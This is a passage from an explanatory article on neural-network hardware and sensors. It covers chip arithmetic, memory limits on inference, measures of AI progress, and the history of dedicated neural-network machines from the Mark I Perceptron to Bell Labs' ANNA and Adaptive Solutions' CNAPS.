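# Neural-network hardware, sensors and the pace of AI progress

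## How chips and sensors limit a learning system

Neural-network hardware is the equipment that carries out the arithmetic of artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. It has ranged from motor-driven dials in the 1950s to data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips. A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so it needs data and circuits that multiply and add quickly. Data about the physical world come from sensors such as cameras, microphones and laser rangefinders. Chips and many sensors have become far cheaper over the same decades in which AI systems became more capable. How much the falling prices contributed to this progress is harder to determine, and depends on what the hardware does inside a learning system.

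### Weights, training and inference

A neural network uses layers of simple units to turn input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for "cat". Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly that input counts, and adds up the products. One multiplication and the addition of its result to the running sum is called a multiply-accumulate. A unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 needs two multiply-accumulates to compute 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. The unit then applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer.

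Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A multiplication or an addition is one FLOP, so a multiply-accumulate is two. A chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these operations it completes each second.

Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, works backward through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Language models read and write text in word-pieces called tokens, and a common rule of thumb is that training one takes six FLOP per weight for each token of training text. The total is called the training compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). A single Nvidia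 H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, would need about ten years to do that much computation at its full theoretical 16-bit speed. Training at this scale therefore requires many chips working at once, with fast links between them.

Inference means using the trained network to get answers, with its weights fixed. Each weight is used in roughly one multiply-accumulate per token, so inference takes about two FLOP per weight for each token.

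### Why a special circuit can beat a general processor

A general-purpose processor (CPU) must run any program, and much of its circuitry is there to predict which instruction comes next and keep assorted data close at hand. Neural networks need little of this circuitry. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, Dean (2019) pointed out that most models combine a handful of operations, chiefly the multiplication of large matrices, and tolerate imprecise arithmetic very well. A chip designer can therefore replace the prediction circuitry with multipliers that work in parallel.

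Nvidia's chips spend a much smaller share of their energy on overhead when each instruction does more arithmetic. According to a 2021 tutorial at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys, a single 16-bit multiply-add uses about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching and decoding the instruction for it uses twenty times as much. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers uses 110 picojoules, with an overhead of only 22%. The overhead is roughly 25 to 30 picojoules in both cases, but the block instruction spreads it over many more multiplications.

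Moving data takes even more energy than issuing instructions. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) reports that, in an older 45-nanometer manufacturing process, a 16-bit multiplication takes 0.62 picojoules, an addition 0.18, and one access to memory outside the chip 640. The fetch therefore uses 800 times as much energy as the multiplication and addition it feeds. Newer processes have changed the ratio, though sources disagree on whether it rose or fell. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports that the energy of arithmetic fell about threefold by the 7-nanometer generation, while access to ordinary memory modules stayed at 1,300 picojoules for 64 bits. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, summarizes Google engineers' figures for the same interval as a 6.3-fold improvement in memory access. The two accounts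 most likely differ because the larger gain applies to memory stacked right beside the processor, an expensive arrangement that AI chips use and ordinary computers do not. In either case, fetching a number once and using it many times saves energy. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) describes a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers in which each unit passes its data directly to its neighbor, so that the chip uses each fetched value more than 100 times.

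Smaller number formats bring a further gain. A number format sets how many bits represent each value and how those bits are split among a sign, an exponent (which sets the range) and a mantissa (which holds the digits). Dean explains that a major part of the multiplier for a mantissa of M bits is an array of (M + 1) × (M + 1) small adding circuits. The standard 32-bit format needs 576 of these circuits, and the standard 16-bit format needs 121. Google's bfloat16 is also 16 bits long but uses more of them for the exponent, so it needs only 64. The H100 also handles two 8-bit formats, with three and two mantissa bits (NVIDIA, 2022), which by Dean's rule need 16 and 9 circuits. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and take less time to move.

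Precision can only be reduced so far. Patel and Singh report that in language models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few intermediate values grow to about a hundred times the typical size, and that crude rounding to 8 bits then badly damages the output. Engineers had to find ways to treat those values separately before they could use 8-bit arithmetic in these models.

In Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, chief scientist Bill Dally credits number formats with a factor of 16 in a thousandfold gain in chip performance, and complex instructions with a factor of 12.5. Slides published by the National Academies extend the series to a 5,000-fold gain in inference speed over 12 years, with finer manufacturing contributing only about a factor of three. Some of that gain comes from counting smaller operations, since the early chips in the series did 32-bit operations and the latest does 4-bit ones.

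Specialization reduces a chip's flexibility. Dean estimates that a new chip takes 18 to 24 months to design and install and must stay useful for at least three years, so designers have to guess what researchers will be running two to five years ahead, and some guess wrong. Cerebras and Groq built chips that kept all their data in fast on-chip memory, which was a plausible plan a decade ago. Language models then outgrew that memory, and both companies had to add external memory (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

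The startup Taalas has gone furthest in the other direction with its HC1 chip, which has the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into the circuit. Heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports the maker's figure of about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator...* (2026) adds that the chip runs no other model, though it allows small add-on adjustments. Most buyers have preferred more flexible hardware. Graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable parallel chips first built to draw images, still bring in roughly 80% of revenue from AI accelerators, by an estimate that Patel and Singh cite.

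### One user, then many

If one H100 runs a model with 10 billion one-byte weights for a single user, the weights take up 10 of the 80 gigabytes of memory that NVIDIA lists for the chip. NVIDIA also lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, which is how much data the chip can read from or write to its memory each second. The listed 8-bit speed is 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, but NVIDIA footnotes that figure as applying with "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips two of every four weights because they are zero. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, advises halving such figures, which gives 1,979 trillion FLOP/s.

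To produce a token the chip must read every weight and do one multiply-accumulate with it. It can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower task sets the pace. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes this as

time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of users served together and C the speed in FLOP/s. For one user, reading takes 10¹⁰ / (3.35 × 10¹²) seconds, or 3.0 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 2 × 10¹⁰ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) seconds, or 10 microseconds. The multipliers are busy for about a third of one percent of the time. A chip with twice the FLOP/s would be no faster here, while twice the bandwidth would double the output from 335 tokens a second to 670.

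The chip cannot generate several of one user's tokens at once, because each token depends on the one before. It can serve several users at once by reading each weight once and applying it to all of them. In Erdil's formula, the time spent reading weights equals the time spent on arithmetic at b = pC / 2B, which is 295 users with these figures. Up to that point, each extra user adds almost no time.

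That is the ideal case, and it leaves out the conversation itself. To avoid reprocessing all the earlier text at every step, the system keeps intermediate results for each past token in a cache, and every user has a separate one. For Llama 3.1 8B the cache takes 128 kilobytes per token, by the formula in Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, or 1.07 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. If the 10-billion-weight model has a cache of the same size, the H100 runs out of memory at 65 users:

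| Users at once | Read per step | Reading time | Arithmetic on weights | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 GB | 3.3 ms | 0.01 ms | 303 | 303 |
| 16 | 27 GB | 8.1 ms | 0.16 ms | 123 | 1,970 |
| 65 | 80 GB | 23.8 ms | 0.66 ms | 42 | 2,730 |

Total output rises ninefold, each user's speed falls to a seventh, and memory remains the limiting factor throughout. Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. Patel and Singh interpret a series of changes to language models' internal design as responses to this one limit.

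Real systems fall short of these limits. Chen timed a model with about 7 billion two-byte weights on an H100 serving a single user and measured 14.8 milliseconds per token, compared with a theoretical minimum of 3.9. On Nvidia's much cheaper L4, which has an eleventh of the bandwidth, the same model ran at 81% of the limit, so the H100's extra bandwidth made it only about four times as fast. Part of the loss was the time the host processor took to launch each small piece of work. Removing that step made the H100 about 26% faster, but each token still took three times the theoretical minimum.

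Training, by contrast, applies the same weights to a very large batch of text at once, as does reading a long prompt, so arithmetic speed usually limits both, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*. A single figure for "chip progress" can therefore mislead. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson.

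### What a sensor contributes

A sensor turns a physical quantity into numbers that a network can take as input. Its resolution is the level of detail it records, such as the number of pixels in a camera or the number of distance readings a laser scanner takes across a scene. Noise is the random error in each reading. Reliability covers how often the device fails or drifts, and how well it works despite rain, glare, dust or wear. The cost per unit limits how many devices can be deployed. Designers have to balance these properties against one another and against the computing available. A one-megapixel color camera taking 30 pictures a second produces about 90 megabytes of raw data every second, and a finer sensor is of little use if the chip behind it cannot process the data fast enough.

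Sensors serve learning systems in two roles, one of which is to produce training data. Researchers trained the image classifiers of the 2010s on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labeled photographs taken by cameras that had no connection to the classifiers. The number and variety of recordings matter most for training data. Random noise does limited harm because it tends to average out over many examples, and the trained system does not need the original sensor.

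A sensor's other role is to supply live input to a system in use. Every car, phone or robot sold needs its own sensor, which adds to the cost of each one, and the system must act on the reading it has. Delay also matters, because a car at highway speed covers about three meters in a tenth of a second. Dean gives the example of an application that identifies diseases in cassava plants using a phone's camera. The fields may have no reliable network, so the phone has to do the computing itself.

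A fall in a sensor's price can help with collecting training data without helping with the sensor's use in a finished machine, or the reverse. Cheap cameras could fill the internet with training pictures years before anyone built a useful machine with a camera on it. An expensive laser scanner on a small test fleet may gather plenty of training data and still be far too expensive for a car sold to the public.

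### Measuring the pace of progress

The pace of capability growth is how fast the best available systems improve at defined tasks. The simplest measure is the yearly change in score on a fixed test, or benchmark. Another is the date when a system first passes a threshold, such as human accuracy. A single benchmark becomes less useful as models improve, because it can't distinguish between excellent models that all score near 100%, just as it can't distinguish between very weak models that all score near zero.

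A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, assigns each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve relates these numbers to the model's score on the benchmark. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores no better than chance, scores rise steadily as capability nears and passes that difficulty, and a model far above it scores close to 100%. Epoch AI fits the numbers to published results, which in its first analysis covered around 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The index can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

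The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests without improving it generally, and one number cannot describe a system that is very good at mathematics and poor at folding laundry. The units are also arbitrary, so a rise of 14 points in a year can be compared with rises in other years but cannot be converted into a percentage gain in capability. No such index exists for the older cases or for most of robotics, so the evidence there is success on particular tasks.

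On the input side, forecasters often use effective compute: training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. If new methods reach the old level of capability with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Training compute is itself the money spent multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, which gives an identity for growth:

growth in effective compute = growth in price-performance × growth in spending × growth in algorithmic efficiency

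Each term is a yearly growth factor. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations, spending doubles and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows ninefold. The hardware half of the identity roughly matches measured growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Their product is 5.2, while training compute grows 5-fold a year. The agreement is less close than it looks, because the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. Price-performance also measures operations per second per dollar of hardware, so the identity assumes that chips run for as long, and as near to full speed, as before.

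The identity does not show what caused what. Cheaper chips can attract more spending, and researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on more hardware. Number formats affect more than one term, because an 8-bit multiplier raises price-performance only after someone has worked out how to train or run a network in 8 bits. The identity has no term for memory bandwidth or sensors.

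A hardware overhang is existing computing power that no known method uses well. When someone finds a better method, AI capability can jump without new chips. Forecasters disagree about how often this happens and how large the jumps would be.

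## Machines built only for neural networks, 1958 to 1998

Engineers built machines specifically for neural networks in two waves. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, they stored the weights in motor-driven dials, chemical cells and magnets. From the mid-1980s, they put the weights on silicon chips, some of which ran small networks hundreds of times faster than the workstations of the day. By the late 1990s, standard processors had taken over most of this work, and many researchers had given up on neural networks.

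### The Mark I Perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, invented the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort patterns into classes. He first ran it in 1958 as a program on an IBM 704, a general-purpose mainframe. His team then built a dedicated machine for it, the Mark I. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes the machine in detail.

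The machine's sensor was a camera with a 20 by 20 grid of 400 photocells in place of film. A photocell that received enough light closed a relay, an electrically operated switch, and sent out 24 volts. Wires carried these voltages to 512 association units. Each unit had up to 15 wires that added voltage and up to 15 that subtracted it, and it switched on if the total exceeded a threshold that the operator set for all units. At a threshold of 32 volts, for instance, a unit needed at least two more lit photocells on its adding wires than on its subtracting ones.

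Each association unit had one weight, stored as the position of a potentiometer, a dial that could set a voltage anywhere between −11 and +11 volts. Eight response units, each with an indicator light, gave the machine's answer. A response unit added up the voltages of its active association units and switched on if the total was above a few thousandths of a volt. This design needed no multiplication, because each association unit contributed either its whole weight or nothing.

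To train the machine, the operator put a pattern in front of the camera and looked at the lights. For each wrong light, the operator flipped a switch that sent a voltage back to the active association units behind the error. Small motors then turned those units' dials to weaken the wrong answer, while the dials of inactive units stayed still. The operator checked every few seconds and stopped when the answer was right. At full voltage a motor turned its dial only a sixteenth of a turn per minute, but a small movement could be enough to switch a response unit. For long experiments, a slide projector showed up to 80 patterns, one every 4 to 60 seconds. A hole drilled in a reserved strip of each slide let light onto a photocell that set the correct response. At that pace, a thousand examples took about one to 17 hours.

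Hay and colleagues write that the Mark I could learn to separate flat patterns by shape, size, position in the field of view or how often they appeared. According to the Computer History Museum, Rosenblatt's machines could recognize simple numbers and letters.

Training changed only the 512 dials. The wires between the photocells and the association units followed a fixed random pattern generated by another IBM 704 program. The hardware version was already less convenient to experiment with than the software one. A researcher could generate a new pattern by punching a different starting number on a card, but installing it in the Mark I meant replugging up to 15,000 connections by hand, which was slow and costly and wore out the sockets.

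ADALINE, a rival network from Stanford, stored its weights in memistors, electrochemical cells whose resistance changed as a current plated metal onto them or stripped it off. Rosenblatt's second machine, Tobermory, processed sound. It stored each weight in a magnetic core with about a hundred distinguishable levels, according to the Computer History Museum's *Tobermory Perceptron analog core memory*.

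Interest in neural-network machines faded after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on what such machines could not compute. For nearly two decades, engineers who built trainable hardware worked almost entirely on adaptive filters, such as circuits that correct distortion on telephone lines.

Slow multiplication may also have held the field back, as Yann LeCun argues in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019). LeCun designed neural networks at Bell Labs in the 1980s and 1990s and later led AI research at Facebook. He says researchers kept using on-off units while multiplication was slow because those units need only addition. But on-off units can't be trained by backpropagation, which works backward from the error to adjust the weights. It needs units whose output varies smoothly, because when a unit jumps between 0 and 1, its output usually doesn't show whether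 a slightly larger weight would have helped. In LeCun's account, smooth units became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-accumulates per second, in the late 1980s. Supercomputers had passed that speed long before, so his explanation is more convincing as a claim about the computers ordinary researchers had on their desks than about what was technically possible.

### Multiplying with currents

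Backpropagation became popular in 1986 and revived interest in networks with several trainable layers, but running them was slow. *Hardware Implementations of Neural Network Models* (1989), from Bell Labs, argues that simulations on standard computers were far too slow for most applications, and that engineers had to build special circuits to get the full benefit.

Analog circuits looked especially attractive because they need very few parts for a multiply-accumulate. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times its conductance (the inverse of resistance). If the voltage represents the input and the conductance represents the weight, the current is their product. For example, two volts across half a millisiemens drive one milliamp. Currents that flow into the same wire add up without extra circuitry. The Bell Labs group used a separate row of resistors for negative weights.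 In *Microelectronic Implementations of Connectionist Neural Networks*, Mackie, Graf and colleagues also argued that placing the arithmetic right beside the stored weights minimizes data movement, an argument that still drives chip design.

In 1986 the group made a grid of 12 by 12 resistors that measured only six thousandths of a millimeter on each side. It had little practical use because nobody could change the weights after manufacture, and the amplifiers and signal converters around the grid cancelled the benefit of such tiny resistors. The next chip had 54 units, with weights that could be set to −1, 0 or +1. It extracted simple features from black-and-white images, but the connections that carried data on and off the chip limited its speed.

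The blog Computer Architecture Today lists neural chips and machines from Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips, Texas Instruments and more than a dozen other companies and universities.

### Intel's ETANN

Intel announced the 80170, or ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network), in 1989. The idea came from a recruiting trip to Caltech, where two Intel managers talked with Carver Mead, a pioneer of brain-inspired analog circuits.

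The chip stored each weight as electric charge on a floating gate, an isolated piece of conductor inside a transistor that keeps its charge when the power is off. As WikiChip's *ETANN* explains, an analog multiplier at each weight produced a current proportional to the input times the stored value, and a shared wire summed the currents. Another circuit then applied the unit's S-shaped output function. The chip had 64 such units and 10,240 weights, split evenly between two arrays. To run a two-layer network, it could compute the first layer with one array, hold the 64 results in buffers, and send them through the second array using the same 64 units.

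ETANN used under two watts and performed about 2 billion multiply-accumulates per second, fast enough to use all of its weights once in about five microseconds. Changing a weight took hundreds of microseconds, long enough for dozens of passes through the network, and repeated changes wore out the storage. Backpropagation adjusts every weight many thousands of times, so users had a strong reason to train on an ordinary computer and copy the finished weights to the chip.

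Kidder and Seligson (1993), in *Fast Recognition of Noisy Digits*, trained a network with 80 inputs, 54 middle units and 10 outputs in software, loaded it onto an ETANN analog chip, and then adjusted the weights to allow for differences between the simulation and the real circuit. The adjustment was necessary because no two analog circuits behave exactly alike, so weights that work on one chip may need correcting on another. On 1,000 machine-written digits, the chip rejected 3.7% as unclear and got 0.9% wrong.

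ETANN worked, but it had few obvious uses. One military project tried to base a missile seeker on it. The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip* reprints a column, written at the time, in which someone at Intel told Dvorak, "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing."

### Bell Labs' ANNA and Net32K

The Bell Labs group had a clearer purpose, to read handwriting. LeCun joined in 1988, developed the first convolutional network there, and used it to recognize handwritten ZIP codes. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often 5 by 5, across an image, so a grid that responds to a vertical stroke responds to it anywhere on the page. Each weight is therefore used in many multiply-accumulates, and neighboring grid positions share most of their pixels.

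The ANNA chip held 4,096 weights, arranged as 64 units with 64 weights each, and reused them to run networks with many more connections. As a grid of weights moved across the image, a shift register passed the pixels along inside the chip, so only a few new ones had to come from outside at each step.

Sackinger, Boser and Jackel describe how the ANNA chip calculated in *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*. The chip stored each weight as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaked away, so two converters on the chip constantly rewrote the weights from an outside memory, with 6-bit precision. Inputs were 3-bit numbers, which allow only eight levels. At each weight, a circuit turned the input into a current scaled by the stored charge. The currents added up on a wire, and another converter turned the total back into a 3-bit number. All data entered and left the chip in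 digital form, which made it easy to connect to ordinary electronics.

ANNA's peak speed was 4 billion operations per second, counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation. LeCun reports that it ran a network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time. *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition* (Säckinger, Boser and colleagues, 1992) reports a speed of 1,000 characters a second for a network with 136,000 connections, and an error rate of about 5%, essentially the same as with 32-bit arithmetic.

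The low precision did make the chip less reliable when the system could refuse doubtful digits, which a post office would leave to a human clerk. On the board that Sackinger and colleagues built, the chip misread 5.3% of digits, compared with 4.9% for full-precision software, and retraining removed the difference. But to get errors down to 1%, the chip had to refuse 13.5% of digits, or 11.5% after retraining, compared with 9.1% for the software.

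Net32K, from the same laboratory, used even lower precision. It had 256 units with 128 weights each, and every weight and input was either +1 or −1. Users could join several units to get 4-bit weights. In *Reconfigurable Neural Net Chip with 32K Connections*, Graf, Janow and colleagues report 320 billion one-bit multiply-accumulates per second, with analog sums accurate to about 5%. Because each result combined hundreds of inputs, many of the rounding errors averaged out.

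Both chips were idle much of the time because data reached them too slowly. ANNA computed 130,000 connections per millisecond, about 3% of its peak speed. Sackinger and colleagues confirm that moving data and instructions limited the board's speed, and estimate that a dedicated control circuit could have made it up to ten times faster. The Net32K board scanned a 512 by 512 image with 32 filters in one second, a job that took a workstation around 30 minutes. According to Graf and colleagues, this used less than 10% of the chip's maximum data throughput, because the link to the host computer delivered only about one picture a second.

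### The programmable alternative

Adaptive Solutions, a startup in Beaverton, Oregon, made its CNAPS chip fully digital. The chip had 64 small processors, which all carried out the same instruction at once, each on its own data. Each processor had a multiplier, an adder and 4 kilobytes of memory for weights. It performed one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, so at 25 million cycles a second the whole chip reached 1.6 billion multiply-accumulates per second. The chip had room for 262,144 8-bit weights, over 25 times as many as ETANN.

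In *CNAPS*, Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991) argue that digital circuits are easier to manufacture than analog ones, calculate more exactly and connect more easily to other equipment. Users could also program the CNAPS chip for different kinds of networks, or for related work such as compressing images. This flexibility required a larger chip with more transistors. CNAPS had 11 million transistors on a chip an inch square, while ANNA had 180,000 on a twentieth of the area and more than twice the peak speed, though it calculated at much lower precision.

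CNAPS could also train networks. McCartor, in *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip*, works through an example with eight chips and a network of 1,900 inputs, 500 middle units and 12 outputs, which has 956,000 weights. One training example takes four clock cycles for each input, four for each middle unit, seven for each output and 360 of overhead:

4 × 1,900 + 4 × 500 + 7 × 12 + 360 = 10,044 cycles

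At 25 million cycles per second, a CNAPS chip can train on 2,489 examples and make about 2.4 billion weight updates per second. These figures come from a detailed simulation of the chip. For comparison, McCartor lists 50 million updates per second for a Cray X-MP supercomputer and 34,000 for a Sun 3 workstation. Hammerstrom and Tahara report that a single CNAPS chip could train NetTalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, in six seconds.

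### Fast chips with too little memory

Mark Holler, who had helped design ETANN at Intel, compared nine neural chips in his 1990 paper *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*. His criticism covered his own chip. For each chip, he divided the multiply-accumulates it could do per second by the number of weights it could store, which gives the number of times per second it could use each weight. In the table, the CNAPS row uses Hammerstrom and Tahara's figures for 8-bit weights, and the other rows use Holler's figures.

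| Chip | Multiply-accumulates per second | Weights stored | Uses of each weight per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T Net32K | 80 billion | 8,000 to 32,000 | 2.5 to 10 million |
| Mitsubishi | 5.6 billion | 28,000 | 200,000 |
| Intel ETANN | 2 billion | 10,240 | 195,000 |
| Bellcore | 0.1 billion | 992 | 101,000 |
| Neural Semiconductor | 0.1 billion | 1,024 | 98,000 |
| Hitachi | 2.3 billion | 73,700 | 31,000 |
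| Caltech | 0.5 billion | 65,536 | 7,600 |
| CNAPS | 1.6 billion | 262,144 | 6,100 |
| Micro Devices | 0.01 billion | 2,048 | 4,900 |

Holler estimated the same ratio at about 100 for the brain, whose neurons fire up to about 100 times a second, and about 1 for a conventional computer. He proposed choosing the ratio so that, in the time a task allows, a system uses each weight about as many times as the weight has distinguishable levels. He reasoned that errors build up as a calculation gets longer. If each step is accurate to 1%, a chain of 100 steps could end up completely wrong, so a longer calculation would be pointless. Vision, speech and handwriting allow about a second, which gives a ratio of about 100.

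The rule is doubtful. Random errors partly cancel, as Graf and colleagues found with Net32K, and the number of times a chip uses a weight each second is not the number of steps in one chain of calculation. His conclusion is sound for a simpler reason. Speech and vision needed larger networks, and running a small one faster did not help. ETANN could run its whole network 195,000 times a second, but a machine that reads 1,000 characters a second needs only 1,000 runs. At that rate, the same arithmetic speed could have served a network of two million weights, if the chip could have stored them.

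Holler called the chips "supersonic slugs" and doubted that they would become a big business soon. He wanted a machine with 10 million weights that could do 1 billion multiply-accumulates per second. Even with CNAPS, holding that many 8-bit weights would have taken 39 chips. Holler expected the solution to come from designs in which one multiplier serves many stored weights, as in CNAPS. He saw that the difficulty would be keeping data flowing fast enough once the weights moved to separate memory chips.

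Modern accelerators follow that plan, though their ratio of computing speed to stored weights is still high. An H100 with its memory full of one-byte weights could use each weight about 12,000 times a second. Its owners can use that speed by processing inputs in large batches, which was not an option for a buyer of ETANN with one stream of images.

### Why Bell Labs went back to standard processors

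Net32K and ANNA were both nearly used commercially to read addresses on envelopes and amounts on bank checks, but AT&T eventually chose software running on digital signal processors (DSPs), standard programmable chips for handling sound and other signals. LeCun concludes that it is hard to bring unusual manufacturing methods and chip designs to market, and that the performance of the whole system matters far more than the raw speed of one part.

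Measurements on the ANNA board support the point about whole systems. Even with the neural chip, the board needed a DSP to fetch the pixels, send the chip its instructions and do the steps before and after the network. Sackinger and colleagues put the DSP alone at about 3 million multiply-accumulates per second and the full board at 10 to 100 times that. At 3 million per second, the DSP alone would run the digit network on about 22 characters a second. The neural chip also sped up only the network's part of the job. If the network takes 80% of the time needed to process a check, even an infinitely fast chip would make the whole job only five times faster.

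ANNA had an advantage on bigger problems. To read ZIP codes whose digits touched or overlapped, the group ran copies of the digit reader at 186 positions across the image, which took about 2 million connections. The DSP alone would have needed about two thirds of a second per image.

That advantage was temporary, because standard chips kept improving. LeCun recalls that only two years after ANNA, convolutional networks could run at the same speed on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. The paper he cites for this appeared in 1996, about four years after ANNA's first results, so the gap may have been somewhat longer. Workstations improved quickly too. The Sun 3 in McCartor's comparison ran trained networks at about 250,000 multiply-accumulates per second in 1988. LeCun's figure for a typical research workstation of the mid-1990s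 is about 5 million, twenty times as many. At that rate of improvement, a tenfold lead lasts little more than five years, and designing a chip and its software takes up part of that time.

AT&T also had less money for risky hardware. Law, in *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, describes how the breakup of the company, agreed in 1982, pushed its laboratories away from fundamental research and toward products. The Bell Labs group had set out to build large neural networks in silicon, but its lasting product was software, which by the late 1990s was reading 10% to 20% of all bank checks in the United States.

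### Did special hardware lead to new methods?

In a 2019 paper, LeCun draws three lessons from this history: new ideas seem limited by the hardware and software available, specialized hardware does not enable new methods, and inspiration from biology is useful but can mislead. He also argues that researchers' tools influence which ideas they are willing to consider. Later writers developed this idea into the "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because it suits the machines of its time.

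The claim about specialized hardware fits the order of events. Rosenblatt ran the perceptron on a mainframe before he built the Mark I. Backpropagation was already popular when Adaptive Solutions designed CNAPS to run it. LeCun's convolutional network was working before his colleagues built ANNA around it. ETANN's users trained their networks on ordinary computers.

However, the order of events supports LeCun's claim only weakly, because most of these chips could hardly have produced a different result. Only three of the nine in Holler's review could train a network, and researchers have little chance of discovering a better training method on a chip that only runs trained networks. Designers also need to know what a chip will compute before they lay out its circuits, so the method almost always comes before the chip.

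CNAPS is a fairer test, because it could train networks, accepted new programs and was far faster than a workstation. Its users applied it to known problems. Mitsubishi used it to read printed Japanese characters at 400 a second. *Artificial neural networks in hardware* (Misra and Saha, 2010) reports that physicists at the H1 particle-collision experiment used CNAPS boards to decide which events to record. No important new training method came out of this work. That agrees with LeCun's claim, although one product with few users is limited evidence.

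CNAPS was flexible and still did not catch on, so it fits less well with LeCun's explanation that the early chips failed partly because they lacked flexibility. Its peak speed may have overstated what users got in practice. Misra and Saha describe a test in which other researchers ran a small problem on two commercial neural computers and found that training was mostly slower than on a workstation, or only moderately faster. LeCun credits the later success of graphics processors to wide availability and well-supported software as well as to flexibility, and a small company's specialized board could not easily match their availability or software support.

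### Hardware, data and software in the 1990s decline

Interest in neural networks fell in the mid-1990s, as AT&T's check readers were coming into wide use. In the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* (2021), LeCun recalls a "black period" in which other researchers mocked neural networks. He stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002. In his 2019 paper, he attributes the decline to a combination of slow hardware, scarce data and poor software, without estimating how much each mattered.

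The hardware explanation for the decline is that workstations were too slow. A typical one did about 10 million FLOP per second, and training even a simple convolutional network for handwriting could take weeks, so a researcher could try only a few ideas a year. But much faster training hardware was on the market. At the usual six FLOP per weight for a training step, such a workstation could make at most 1.7 million weight updates a second, while McCartor's eight-chip CNAPS board could make 2.4 billion. In theory, the board would have cut two weeks of training to about 15 minutes. The real gain would have been smaller, because a convolutional network would have suited the board less well than McCartor's example did. The decline happened even though such boards existed, which suggests that faster arithmetic alone would not have prevented it.

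Data were scarce because someone had to collect and label every example. Before the internet supplied pictures and text in bulk, LeCun writes, large datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech. According to Law, the US Postal Service collected, sorted and photographed ZIP codes from real envelopes, which gave the Bell Labs group about 10,000 images of digits. An early system trained on them misread 6% of the digits, while the group estimated that people misread 2.5%. Postal workers corrected the errors of the systems in use. Few other problems had such a large institution to collect data. With only 10,000 examples, a faster chip would have let researchers train the same network more often, but it would not have given them more examples to train on.

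Software mainly affected how widely the methods spread. LeCun and his colleague Léon Bottou began writing their own neural-network simulator in 1987 because nothing suitable existed. AT&T did not release it as open source until 2002, when few people still wanted it. Other laboratories that read the group's papers had to rebuild the tools themselves, along with many small tricks that made training work. This helps explain why a method that was reading millions of checks had so few followers, though it is weak evidence about what the method could have done with better hardware.

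Researchers also had an attractive alternative to neural networks in the support vector machine, which had a simpler training problem and a well-developed mathematical theory. Vladimir Vapnik, who worked in the same department, helped to develop it. In *Image Processing Research Dept at AT&T Labs Research*, LeCun credits the method with starting a subfield of machine learning.

Handwriting and speech recognition help to separate these explanations because both had large datasets for the time. In handwriting, neural networks succeeded commercially on standard processors, so 1990s hardware was good enough for at least one valuable task once the data existed. In speech, older statistical methods stayed ahead until about 2009, when groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM cut error rates significantly with deeper networks. Scarce data cannot fully explain that delay. Researchers needed faster computers,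 better training methods, or both, and the two were available by 2009.

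## The camera on a chip and the supply of training images

The Bell Labs digit-reading networks learned from about 10,000 images that the US Postal Service had gathered. In 2009 a group at Princeton University released the first version of ImageNet, with 3.2 million labeled photographs from the web. In the years between, cameras became electronic, cheap and common, in large part because of a new way to read a picture off a silicon chip.

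### Moving charge across a chip

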